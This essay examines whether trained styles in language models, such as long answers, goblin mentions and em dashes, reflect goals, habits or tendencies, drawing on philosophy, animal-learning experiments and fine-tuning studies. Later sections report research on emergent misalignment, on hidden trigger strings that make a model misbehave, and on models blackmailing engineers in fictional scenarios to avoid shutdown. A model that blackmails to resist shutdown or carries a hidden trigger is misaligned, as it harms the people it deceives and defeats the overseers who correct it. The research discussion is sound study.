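Philosophers disagree about what a desire is, so whether a model could want long answers depends partly on the theory. The simplest form of the most widely held theory, which is based on action, says that to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. Any model that usually writes long answers would then desire them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the standard objection that, on this theory, a woman with a stutter would count as wanting to stutter.

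Most defenders therefore define desire partly in terms of belief, saying that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Janet wants a mango if she is disposed to look in the fridge, go to the shop or ask a friend, depending on where she thinks the mangoes are. A model would meet this standard if it changed how it produced a long answer when its information changed, for example by continuing in a second message after learning that the first would be cut short. It would not meet the standard just by having a low probability of ending the answer.

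Even this version may count too many states as desires. Dennis Stampe describes a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will produce a double fault, and whose nerves then make him serve that way, though he doesn't want to double fault. Some philosophers reply that a desire is a state whose function is to produce the action, and that a belief about double faults has no such function.

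On pleasure-based theories, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. On these theories, a model that pursued length by every available route would still not want it unless it also enjoyed long answers, and there is no agreed way to check whether it does.

Other philosophers hold that to want something is to believe that it is good, or for it to appear good to you. A model would then want to give long answers only if it represented them as good, and producing them would not be enough. One puzzle for this view is that rats seem to want to get away from cats, although they probably have no concept of goodness.

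Timothy Schroeder defends a theory on which a creature desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning. The creature need not be able to move or feel. In language model training, though, a separate reward model or a program usually supplies the reward, so the policy's representations of length may play no part in driving the learning. Once the weights are fixed, the policy could have desires of this kind only if it still learned from rewards in some other way, perhaps within a conversation.

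Holistic theories count something as a desire if it has enough of the usual signs of one. A model that pursued length flexibly and treated it as good might count as wanting length, even if it felt nothing. Flexible pursuit is the easiest of these signs to test, because it shows in behaviour.

### Intrinsic and instrumental ends

An end can be intrinsic and instrumental at once. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a father wants his child to do well both for the child's sake and because he would lose sleep otherwise. A model could likewise want to write long responses for their own sake and also because it expects them to please graders. An end is merely instrumental if the agent would drop it on learning that it no longer served any of the agent's other ends.

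Some wants fit neither description. Someone who wants to be civil may want to avoid shouting at a drunk outside the window, because holding back is itself civil behaviour, not a step towards it. Philosophers call this second want a realizer desire. If a model wanted to be thorough, it might want a long answer as an instance of thoroughness. It would then have no reason to write six paragraphs when someone asks who wrote *1984*, because one name is a complete answer.

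### The devaluation test

Animal psychologists had to separate ends from habits in creatures that could not explain themselves. A hungry rat that presses a lever earns the same food pellets whether it presses because it wants the food and expects to get it, or because the sight of the lever sets off the pressing without any thought of food.

In 1981 Adams and Dickinson found a way to tell the difference, which Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe. The experiment had three stages:

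1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. The experimenters made the rats ill with injections of lithium chloride. For one group the illness went with eating the pellets, and these rats came to eat fewer of them. For the other group the illness and the pellets came at separate times.
3. The rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

The rats that had learned to associate the pellets with illness pressed the lever less than the others. Withholding the pellets in the last stage was essential, because a rat that received a nasty pellet after each press could have learned from that to stop. Since these rats had never experienced a press that led to a nasty pellet, they had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the pellets. The second group showed that illness by itself was not the cause.

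Adams then varied the amount of training in a study published in 1982. One group of rats earned 100 rewards for pressing and another earned 500 before the pellets lost their value. Afterwards, the rats with 100 rewards pressed less than rats whose pellets were still good, while those with 500 pressed just as much. This suggests that an action can begin as a means to an outcome and become a habit with enough repetition.

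Long training produces habits less reliably than this suggests. Colwill and Rescorla found that rats stayed sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) notes that de Wit and colleagues tried five times to create habits in healthy people by overtraining them and failed each time. Dickinson has suggested that the number of repetitions matters less than what the animal experiences. An animal that presses constantly rarely finds out what happens when it doesn't press, so it may lose track of the connection between pressing and food.

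A negative result can also mislead. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, pulling a chain and pressing a lever, to get a sugar solution. Some rats had an injection that made them ill straight after their only session with sugar. Others had it six hours later, too late to link the illness with the taste. In the test the next day, the first group performed the second action less often than the others did, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar again after the illness also performed the first action less often. An experimenter who measured only the first action, before the rats had tasted the sugar again, could easily have mistaken it for a habit.

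### Beliefs about what an action brings

In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defend a standard they first proposed in 1990, under which an animal's action is intentional only if it comes from a rational combination of a belief about what the action will bring and a desire for that result. The devaluation test changes the desire, but to test the belief, an experimenter has to change what the action leads to.

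One way to test whether an animal acts in order to get a reward is to make the action cancel the reward. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that has learned that a visual signal means food, and so pecks at the signal. The experimenter withholds the food whenever the pigeon pecks, so the signal stops predicting food and the pecking dies out. The food then returns, the signal predicts food again, and the pigeon resumes pecking. This cycle can continue indefinitely, whereas a pigeon that understood the arrangement would keep still.

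A response can pass a test of whether it depends on its consequences and fail a test of whether it depends on their value, or the reverse. According to Hurley's *Making sense of animals*, rats keep approaching a food tray even when doing so cancels the food, but they approach less as soon as the food has been paired with illness. Rats press a lever less when it stops producing food, but devaluing the food often reduces pressing only after they have tasted it again.

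In reinforcement learning, the contrast between habits and goal-directed actions resembles a contrast between two ways of storing what an agent has learned. *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making* (Shea, Krug and Tobler, 2008) describes a habit system that stores a value for each action and a goal-directed system that represents what each action leads to. Suppose that pressing a lever yields a pellet 90% of the time and a pellet is worth 10 points. The habit system stores 0.9 × 10 = 9 as the value of pressing. If the pellet's worth falls to −5, the goal-directed system can immediately recalculate the value as −4.5, but the habit system keeps the stored 9 until the agent has pressed the lever many more times and had worse outcomes than expected.

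An agent can also store part of the calculation. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes the successor representation, a stored prediction of how often an agent will visit each future state under its current policy. The agent stores the value of those states separately. It can therefore adjust quickly when the pellet loses its value, but slowly when the lever starts leading somewhere else. To show that an agent understands the consequences of its actions, a researcher would have to change both the pellet's value and where the lever leads.

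### When a means becomes an end

The personality psychologist Gordon Allport argued that a motive can outlive the need that produced it, which he called functional autonomy. *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (Allport, 1937) gives the example of a man who went to sea to earn a living and, now a wealthy banker, longs for the sea more than ever. It also describes a good workman who can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when high standards cost him money. A model might similarly start writing at length because graders like it and end up wanting length for its own sake.

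Schroeder's account of learning offers one way this could happen. A baby wants a full stomach and a dry bottom, and its mother's presence often comes before both. Reward-based learning can then give the baby an intrinsic desire for her presence, whether or not it understands how she helps.

But some of Allport's other examples look more like habits. He mentions rats that learned a routine when hungry and still perform it when full. In one experiment, a researcher put an irritating coating on rats' ears. A month after the experiment began, a microscope showed no irritation, but the rats were still making many extra cleaning movements. Allport also includes tics and stammers.

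A devaluation test would not separate these cases from the sailor's, because the behaviour continues even though the sailor no longer needs the wages and the rats no longer have sore ears. Blocking the usual route would show the difference. A sailor with no ship might buy a small boat or a house on the coast, but a rat that could not reach its ears would probably not look for another way to clean them.

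A devaluation test on a language model has the same problem. If a model keeps writing at length after learning that length no longer pleases anyone, length was probably not a means of pleasing people, but it could still be an intrinsic end or a habit.

### How widely a behaviour appears and what controls it

Someone who asks whether a model's style is an end or a context-bound habit has combined two questions. One is how widely the behaviour appears. The other is what controls it, and the answer to either leaves the other open:

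| | In one setting | Almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| End | A woman studies her rivals and changes her openings to win at her chess club, but doesn't mind losing at cards. | A miser saves money at home, at work and on holiday, and finds new ways to save when prices change. |
| Habit | A man reaches for the kitchen light switch where it was before the renovation. | A retired teacher makes every point twice, to shopkeepers and grandchildren alike, although they heard her the first time. |

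The chess player's goal may be real even if it shows up only in chess. Hurley argues that an agent's reasons can be confined to one kind of situation, which she calls an island of practical rationality. She imagines a monkey that sees A dominate B and B dominate C, works out that A dominates C, and uses this knowledge to pursue several goals. The same monkey might be unable to work out which of three trees has the most fruit. On Hurley's view, it is an agent because within the social setting it can combine the same end with different means, and the same means with different ends.

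The teacher repeats herself whenever someone is listening, so her habit shows up in many settings. Chatbots have a similarly common cue, because nearly everything they write follows a message from a user. A habit tied to that cue would appear in conversations about plants, tax and poetry, and would be easy to mistake for a general goal.

### What each reading predicts

The four readings lead to different expectations once researchers do more than count words:

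| Reading | The context changes | The user asks for brevity | Length is blocked but a substitute is open | Length has a cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic end | Long answers wherever the end is active, by whatever means the setting allows | Shortens only as far as other aims require, and adds text where the request leaves room | Uses the substitute to produce more text | Gives up something else for length, but less often as the price rises |
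| Instrumental end | Long answers only where length seems likely to help or please | Shortens readily, because the request shows that a long answer won't please | Uses the substitute only if it serves the further aim | Shortens once the cost exceeds the expected benefit |
| Habit | Long answers where the trained cues are present | Stays long or drifts back, unless the request is itself a trained cue for brevity | Ignores the substitute unless it resembles a trained cue | Continues until new training weakens the response |
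| Bare tendency | Length follows whatever text the new context makes probable | Shortens as far as the request makes short text probable | Doesn't seek out the substitute | Changes only if mentioning the cost changes which text is probable |

Changing the context reveals least about what controls the behaviour, since ends and habits can both be narrow or wide. Asking for brevity reveals only a little more. Developers often train models to follow instructions, so a model could comply because pleasing the user is one of its ends, because the request is a trained cue, or because short text usually follows such requests. A refusal to shorten would be more informative, although a strong habit could also cause it.

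Ends, means and habits are easiest to tell apart when the model is offered a substitute for a long answer. Suppose a researcher limits answers about cacti to 50 words and adds an optional notes field, telling the model that nobody will read it. If length were an end in itself, the model would have a reason to fill the field. If length were a means of informing the user, the model would put the most useful facts in the 50 words and leave the field empty. If long answers were a habit, the model might run into the limit and be cut off mid-sentence. However, models have learned to fill in many things that resemble an empty field, so the researcher would also have to check whether the model fills such fields when its answers have no limit.

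To measure what a model will give up to write more, researchers need something that matters to it. They can't assume that points or money do, but they could use something the model already pursues reliably, such as getting an answer right. If the model wants length, its willingness should also depend on how much it has to give up. A model that gives up one correct answer in a hundred for the chance to write more should be less willing to give up one in two.

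Habits and mere tendencies are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone, because the cue for a habit can also be described as part of the context that makes long text probable. They differ mainly in their history. If the starting model already wrote answers of the same length to the same prompts, there is no reason to think a reward created a habit. A model may also fit more than one row. For example, it could have a habit of adding lists and still choose the length of each item with the reader in mind.

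### What is the outcome for a released model?

Adams and Dickinson knew which outcome to devalue, because their rats had worked for pellets. For a language model, the choice is much less obvious. The outcome could be the score a long answer earned in training, the reader's approval, the information the reader gains, or the length itself. The score usually did not appear in any text the model read, and there is no score after release.

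Each choice of outcome calls for a different experiment. To devalue approval, a researcher could tell the model that this reader dislikes long answers. To devalue information, the researcher could tell it that the reader already knows the details. If the outcome is length itself, the researcher can't devalue it without changing the model's goals. That would probably take retraining, and the experiment would no longer test how the existing model responds to new information.

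Schulz and Scheuber propose a design that avoids some of this uncertainty by giving a language-model agent an outcome to work for. Researchers would train two identical copies of the agent to earn rewards by responding to cues, one briefly and the other at length. In a separate phase, they would set the reward to zero or tell both copies that the outcome is now worthless, then test them without feedback. If long training had created a habit, only the copy trained at length should keep responding, and it should still retain what it learned about which response earns which outcome.

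A language model told that something is worthless may produce the expected behaviour without ever having wanted the outcome, because it has read many accounts of what people do in that situation. Schulz and Scheuber suggest asking models from other developers to predict the result beforehand. If those models predict it correctly, the experiment can't distinguish a want from a continuation of familiar text. Schulz and Scheuber put more weight on intervening inside the network. If silencing a pathway that links the cue directly to the response made the agent stop working for the worthless outcome, this would be good evidence that a habit had been in control. Researchers may not be able to find such a pathway in a language model.

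When a lever stops delivering pellets, a rat keeps learning, and its pressing eventually fades even if it still likes pellets. A released chatbot's weights are fixed, so it can't unlearn long answers in this way. Their persistence after release therefore fits all four readings.

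## Whether a rewarded style stays in the context where it was rewarded

A developer can reward a style in one setting only, such as when a user has asked for a playful tone. If the style turns up elsewhere, training must have changed something that the settings share. In the best-documented case from a commercial product, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins in late 2025. In smaller experiments, researchers have controlled both the style a model learned and the prompts used during training.

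### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the first clear signs that ChatGPT was mentioning goblins more often to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar, so the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Neither increase seemed especially alarming at the time.

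Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found many of them in conversations with users who had selected a personality called Nerdy, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Selecting Nerdy added a system prompt (instructions that the model reads before the conversation starts) that told the model to enjoy the strangeness of the world and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

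If 100,000 responses contained 300 mentions of goblins, about 200 would come from the 2,500 Nerdy responses, or 8 per 100 responses. The other 97,500 responses would contain the remaining 100, or about 0.1 per 100. Mentions of goblins were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the others.

The system prompt explains part of this, since a model told to be playful will probably use more whimsical metaphors whether or not anyone rewards them. To see what training added, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, separating those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" from those that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

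That percentage measures how often the reward favoured answers with creatures, but not by how much, although the company describes the rewards as particularly high. The answers also differed in more than one word, and those with goblins may have been more playful throughout, in which case the reward was responding to the playfulness. The policy would have learned to write about goblins either way, because answers with goblins scored higher.

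### The same relative rise without the prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but over the course of training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion with and without that prompt. If the model had learned to mention goblins only under the Nerdy prompt, mentions under other prompts should have stayed flat.

The way a language model picks words may explain this. The model gives every token a score, exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total to get probabilities. If training adds c to the score of a rare word, the word's probability grows by a factor of about exp(c), however improbable it was before, so adding 0.7 roughly doubles it. If training raised the scores of creature words by a similar amount with and without the Nerdy prompt, their probabilities would rise by about the same factor in both cases. The prompt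 would still make the word "goblin" much more likely, as it presumably did before training, but the increase in score from training would hardly depend on the prompt.

Because the starting rates differ so much, the same relative rise produces very different absolute rises. At the rates above, a doubling takes Nerdy responses from 8 mentions per 100 to 16, and other responses from 0.1 per 100 to 0.2. Someone using ChatGPT without the Nerdy personality might never have noticed the increase.

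The evidence that the Nerdy reward caused both rises is good but indirect. A second reward that favoured creature words under every personality would have produced the same pattern, and OpenAI's account does not include a training run without the Nerdy reward. OpenAI says only that the evidence, taken together, suggests transfer from the Nerdy training.

### How the goblins reached GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. Given the shares above, moving Nerdy users to other personalities would cut mentions by about two thirds if nothing else changed. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

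The company describes a feedback loop in training. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often as it trains. Developers then reuse some of its answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a model trained on them becomes more likely to write about goblins. When the company searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

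If 2% of the examples mention goblins, a model trained only to imitate them should mention goblins in about 2% of similar answers. For the rate to rise, there has to be a further reward for mentioning goblins, or the examples selected for training have to mention them more often than ordinary answers do. GPT-5.5 began training before anyone had found the cause, so the old reward and the unfiltered examples may both have contributed. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much each did.

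The spread from one model to the next is therefore poor evidence of a lasting motive. GPT-5.5 was trained on text that earlier models had written, and it could have picked up "goblin" from that text even if those models had no preference for the word. GPT-5.5 might have developed such a preference itself, but the training explains the increase without one.

Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex immediately noticed its mentions of goblins and other creatures. Agents outside OpenAI's own products may have made them too. Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* reports that Barron Roth, a Google employee, searched his messages from agents running on GPT-5.5 and found that at least one had used "goblin" several times in a day. This evidence comes from one person's messages, and the agent's own instructions could have made it playful.

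For models trained later, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out training data with creature words. For GPT-5.5, it could only add a line to Codex's base instructions telling it not to mention such creatures. The line appears twice, according to TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have published goblin counts for GPT-5.6 or any later model, so outsiders can't tell how well the changes to training worked. Even a fall to zero would not show which change mattered, since the company made both.

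### Teaching one style without the other

Fine-tuning experiments test more cleanly when a style spreads. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) took short school mathematics questions and rewrote the answers in Spanish and in capital letters, keeping them correct. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the result and then gave it ordinary chat prompts unrelated to mathematics. The model answered those in capitalized Spanish too. Nothing in the training data had indicated that the style was only for mathematics.

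The researchers then repeated the training with a sentence added before each example, such as "You always speak in Spanish." They left the answers unchanged and removed the sentence for the test. The model almost never used Spanish on the chat prompts, but it still often wrote in capitals. When the added sentence asked for capitals instead, the model kept the Spanish and dropped the capitals. This technique, called inoculation prompting, adds an instruction that asks for a trait during training so that the trait is weaker when the instruction is absent.

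Inoculation also worked when the styles came in separate examples. Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers, half of them in Spanish and half in French. Without inoculation, the model later used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When they added the sentence about Spanish to the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French. Inoculating the French half had the opposite effect.

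Their explanation is that the added sentence makes the trait less surprising. In supervised fine-tuning, the push to raise the score of the correct token is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. Suppose an answer begins with a Spanish word that the model would normally give a probability of 1%, so the push is 0.99. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 95%, the push falls to 0.05. Training then barely changes the model's tendency to speak Spanish, but the model still has to learn the capitals because they remain unexpected.

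Two further experiments support this account. In the first, Tan and colleagues trained a Qwen model to write in capitals after "You are Alice." and in Spanish after "You are Bob." They then fine-tuned it on Spanish text in capitals, with one of these sentences in front. Bob's sentence worked about as well as a direct instruction to write in Spanish at keeping the model from learning to write in Spanish, even though it doesn't mention any language. Alice's sentence was less effective at keeping the model from learning to write in capitals, and the researchers could not explain why.

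The second experiment used computer code with hidden security flaws. Fine-tuning a model on such code can make it express harmful views on other subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Sentences that described the flaws or called the assistant malicious reduced this effect, but a similarly worded sentence that didn't mention the flaws did not. To reduce the effect, a sentence had to make the trait predictable, not just mark the training context.

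In emergent misalignment, the behavior that spreads can also differ from the behavior in the training examples. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless statements of odd taste, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the models gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Examples with popular tastes did not have this effect. A developer who rewards an eccentric style would therefore be wise to check the model's other behavior as well.

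Like an inoculation prompt, the Nerdy prompt called for playfulness during training, but it didn't call for creatures. If the results for supervised fine-tuning carry over, the prompt should have done more to keep general playfulness within the training context than to keep goblins there. The comparison is uncertain because in reinforcement learning the model writes its own examples. A prompt that called for goblins would make them more frequent, giving the reward more of them to reinforce. GRPO would have little left to reward only if nearly every answer had a goblin, as happened with the boxed answers in mathematics. Tan and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning, though they cite work by Azarbal and others in which a similar method helped in reinforcement learning.

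### Inoculation is less selective than it looked

Even in the original experiment, the sentence about Spanish somewhat reduced GPT-4.1's use of capitals, though not a smaller Qwen model's. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) found a much larger side effect in *Shifting the Gradient*, where they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on harmful answers written entirely in capitals and tried to make it learn the capitals but not the harmfulness.

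| Training on harmful answers in capitals | Harmfulness score, 0 to 100 | Answers in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 91.9 | 99.4% |
| One of three prompts, drawn at random for each example | 31.5 | 54.8% |

Almost half of the capitals disappeared, even though the prompts asked for an evil assistant and had nothing to do with capitals. With a single fixed prompt, the model learned hardly any of the harmfulness, but it didn't learn the capitals either.

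A difference in method accounts for some of the disagreement. The earlier study used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which trains a model only on the answers. Grant and colleagues trained on every token, including the prompts, and report that this makes inoculation suppress accompanying traits more strongly. Whether a developer can remove one style and keep one that accompanies it may therefore depend on details of the training code unrelated to style.

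The effect of inoculation depends heavily on what the added prompt asks for. The side effect could mean that inoculation merely ties everything in the training data to the prompt, in which case any distinctive prompt would work. Grant and colleagues tested this with random sentences and neutral instructions, which left 97% and 95% of the harmfulness in place. Prompts asking for flattery left 66% on average, though results varied widely between prompts. The setting also has some influence, because most of the harmfulness that survived inoculation disappeared when the researchers changed the system prompt between training and testing.

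The researchers also found that training on harmful examples normally pushes the model's activations further along a direction associated with harmfulness, and that inoculation prompts brought this push close to zero. This is consistent with the idea that inoculation works by making the trait less surprising. However, inoculation still worked when they removed the push entirely, so that explanation must be incomplete.

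Inoculation has much less effect on a trait the model already has. Grant and colleagues took a model that had learned moderately harmful behaviour (a score of 34.3) and continued training it on such examples. Single inoculation prompts lowered the score by 8.7 points on average, and drawing from three prompts made no real difference compared with ordinary training. If style behaves the same way, a developer who discovers a tic after several rounds of training will have trouble removing it by explaining it in later prompts.

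### What brings a suppressed style back

A model may still be able to produce a style that no longer appears in ordinary use. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt, sometimes an unlikely one, could bring back inoculated traits fairly easily. For example, telling a model that it writes secure code could restore the misalignment it had learned from insecure code.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) tests which prompts bring back a style that inoculation prompting has suppressed. The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on capitalised answers in languages other than English. They added "You always capitalize your responses." to the training prompts so that the models would be less likely to capitalise without that instruction. Each model then answered 400 chat questions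 under system prompts that asked for capitals, forbade them, or suggested an announcement or a formal speech, and under an empty system prompt. An answer counted as capitalised if at least 80% of it was in capitals.

For each system prompt, the researchers recorded the model's internal activations just before it began to answer and measured how similar they were to the average activations on the training examples. This similarity strongly predicted how often the capitals returned, with a rank correlation of 0.90 for the smaller model and 0.92 for the larger one. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put the prompts in the same order. Similarity between the wording of a prompt and that of the inoculation prompt predicted little, with correlations of −0.24 and −0.19.

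Wording may have done badly partly because the prompts that forbade capitals share most of their words with the inoculation prompt but ask for the opposite.

The high correlations are also less informative than they seem, because the measure may partly detect the capitals themselves and not their cause. Kwon and colleagues used the layer of the network that gave the best prediction, and for capitals this was close to the output in both models. Activations that close to the output largely encode the next token, so when a model is about to start a word in capitals, its activations will resemble those of a model that was about to do so in training.

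The same study's results on misalignment are less open to this objection, because the best layers were nearer the middle of the network. The correlations for misalignment were 0.89 and 0.77, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for wording. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that all these results are correlations, and they did not change the activations to test whether the behaviour would change too.

If the finding holds up, a developer can't list the contexts where a style will appear by looking for prompts that resemble the training prompt. A request for programming help looks nothing like the Nerdy prompt, but it might put a model in a similar internal state. That could be one reason the goblins were so noticeable in Codex, which OpenAI jokingly calls "quite nerdy", though nobody seems to have measured this.

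### Why training on character often stays narrow

Developers who want a trait to spread frequently find that it doesn't. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's Claude models often change their behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Where the goblins came from*, by contrast, describes a reward whose effects spread beyond the one setting in which it applied.

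OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* is consistent with Lindsey's remark. A model trained on documents about misaligned AI before its final stages of training behaved worse on tests that resembled the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after training on reasoning. More realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour showed no such effect, and documents about well-behaved AI did not lead to substantially different scores on them.

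*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a summary of research, also reports that models from several companies blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Training a model on similar scenarios stopped the blackmail in those scenarios but did not reduce misalignment on separate tests.

The contrast has several possible explanations, and part of it may come from how people measure success. Outside the Nerdy personality, mentions of goblins doubled or tripled from a very low base, and observers called this spreading. Nobody would say that honesty training had spread if it made a model honest in 0.2% of new situations instead of 0.1%. Judged by frequency, the goblin habit was also narrow, since its rate under the Nerdy prompt was 78 times higher.

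The word "goblin" also carries over to new contexts more easily than honesty does. It fits into an answer about tax, poetry or a broken program, so a general increase in its score takes effect almost everywhere. To be honest, a model has to notice when a question could lead it to mislead someone, work out the honest answer and write something different each time. Learning to do this in conversations about medicine may not help it recognise the same kind of situation while editing a spreadsheet.

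Later training can also affect the two differently. An occasional mention of a goblin doesn't make a program fail or a sum come out wrong, so a reward for correct results doesn't penalize it. Training on reused answers can then reinforce it. A change in character may conflict with what later training rewards, or fade while the model trains on other things, as the effect of the documents did.

Training examples without the behaviour in other contexts also help confine it to the intended one. In an experiment on hidden triggers, Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a special string in the prompt, with 6,000 examples of secure code without the string. The model learned to misbehave when the string was present and to behave well otherwise. Their training on Alice and Bob likewise included ordinary English answers under a standard prompt. By contrast, the Nerdy reward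 applied only under the Nerdy prompt, so it could not penalise mentions of goblins under other prompts.

No one has tested these explanations against each other. To do so, a researcher could reward one model for a single word and another for a trait such as candour, in the same setting and for the same number of steps, with and without contrasting examples. The researcher would need to measure spread the same way in both models, preferably as absolute rates.

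### What the goblins' spread says about ends

How widely a behaviour appears doesn't show what controls it. A small increase in the word's score could make goblins appear in every kind of conversation, so their spread can't show that the model wanted anything. The return of suppressed capitals doesn't show whether the model had a goal either, because a prompt could trigger either a goal or a habit.

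The pattern of spread is slight evidence against the reading that the model learned to use goblins as a means of pleasing people. If it had, it should have learned to use them mostly with people who seemed likely to enjoy them, and training should have raised mentions by a larger proportion under the Nerdy prompt than elsewhere. The proportions were nearly equal, which suggests that training added something that depends less on the audience. But a model with a crude belief that everyone likes goblins would produce the same figures, and so would one with a habit of mentioning goblins, a bare tendency to mention them, or a liking for goblins themselves.

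The raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons suggest that the model learned something broader than one or two words. They don't show that it had a goal of mentioning creatures and was looking for substitutes for "goblin", because it would only need substitutes if something stopped it from using that word. These creatures were already in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, where nothing had prevented the model from writing "goblin".

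## What trained models do when told to write differently or free to choose

A user who asks for a short answer is asking the model to stop writing the long answers that training rewarded. Researchers have tested many released models with such requests, and these tests are the closest available equivalent to the devaluation test on rats.

### How an instruction differs from devaluation

In both cases, the experimenter changes something after training and checks whether behaviour changes before any new learning occurs. But Adams and Dickinson spoiled the pellets and left the lever alone, so the rats had to infer that pressing was no longer worthwhile. An instruction to use fewer than 50 words states the required behaviour directly, and a model can follow it without having learned what long answers were for. Telling the model only that the reader already knows the details would be closer to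 spoiling the pellets.

As the table of predictions showed, a model could shorten its answer on request under any of the four readings. A failure to shorten is informative only if the model can comply. Unlike a rat, which can certainly stop pressing a lever, a model asked for exactly 12 words may fail because it miscounts.

### Markdown goes, em dashes sometimes stay

Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked twelve models from five companies for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics. Each model wrote one set freely and another with an added instruction to write only in flowing prose, with no Markdown, headers, bullet points, bold text or lists. This produced about 10,000 words per model in each condition, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which covered only three topics.

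The instruction removed nearly all the Markdown. Claude Haiku 3.5 kept 0.9 features per 1,000 words and the other eleven models had none. The instruction's effect on em dashes varied much more across models. The table gives rates per 1,000 words for nine of the models.

| Model | Markdown features, free | Em dashes, free | Em dashes, no Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.27 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
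| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.15 | 8.29 | 1.31 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.47 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6.03 | 4.16 | 4.23 |
| GPT-4o | 5.38 | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.06 | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For comparison, eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 dashes per 1,000 words, ranging from 0.33 to 17.12. GPT-4.1 therefore uses a lot of dashes, but some human writers use more.

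A one-sentence request for plain prose is enough to stop these models from using headers and lists, whatever causes that formatting. This is evidence against a strong formatting habit, unless the models were also trained to respond to such requests, which is quite likely.

### Does structure leak into the dash?

Freeburg attributes the remaining em dashes to training on Markdown, where hyphens and dashes mark boundaries such as the start of a list item or a break between sections. On this account, models trained on a lot of Markdown learn a tendency to mark structure, and when an instruction rules out headers and lists, they use em dashes instead because these are also ordinary punctuation.

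A simpler explanation is that the instruction never mentioned dashes. A model that followed it exactly would not change its use of dashes, and GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash roughly fit that description. To check this, Freeburg gave four models a further instruction that explicitly forbade em dashes.

| Em dashes per 1,000 words | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
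| Free | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| Markdown forbidden | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Markdown and em dashes forbidden | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Explicitly forbidding dashes cut GPT-4.1's use of them by more than half and DeepSeek V3's by two thirds. Many of the dashes that remained after the first instruction were apparently there because it hadn't forbidden them. Even when told not to use dashes, GPT-4.1 used more than the human average, and in a few essays with a target of 5,000 words it used 6.97 per 1,000 words. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost stopped using them before the prompt forbade them.

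Leaking doesn't explain these results much better. If a blocked urge were finding another outlet, models should use more dashes when they stop using headers and lists. Most used fewer, and the two small rises in the first experiment could easily be due to chance. The Claude results fit a weaker version of the idea, in which dashes and Markdown belong to the same manner of writing and a request for flowing prose suppresses both. Markdown and dashes in the free essays had a correlation of 0.57 across the twelve models, but this is weak evidence because the sample is small and several of the models come from the same company. This version also doesn't explain the GPT-4.1 results.

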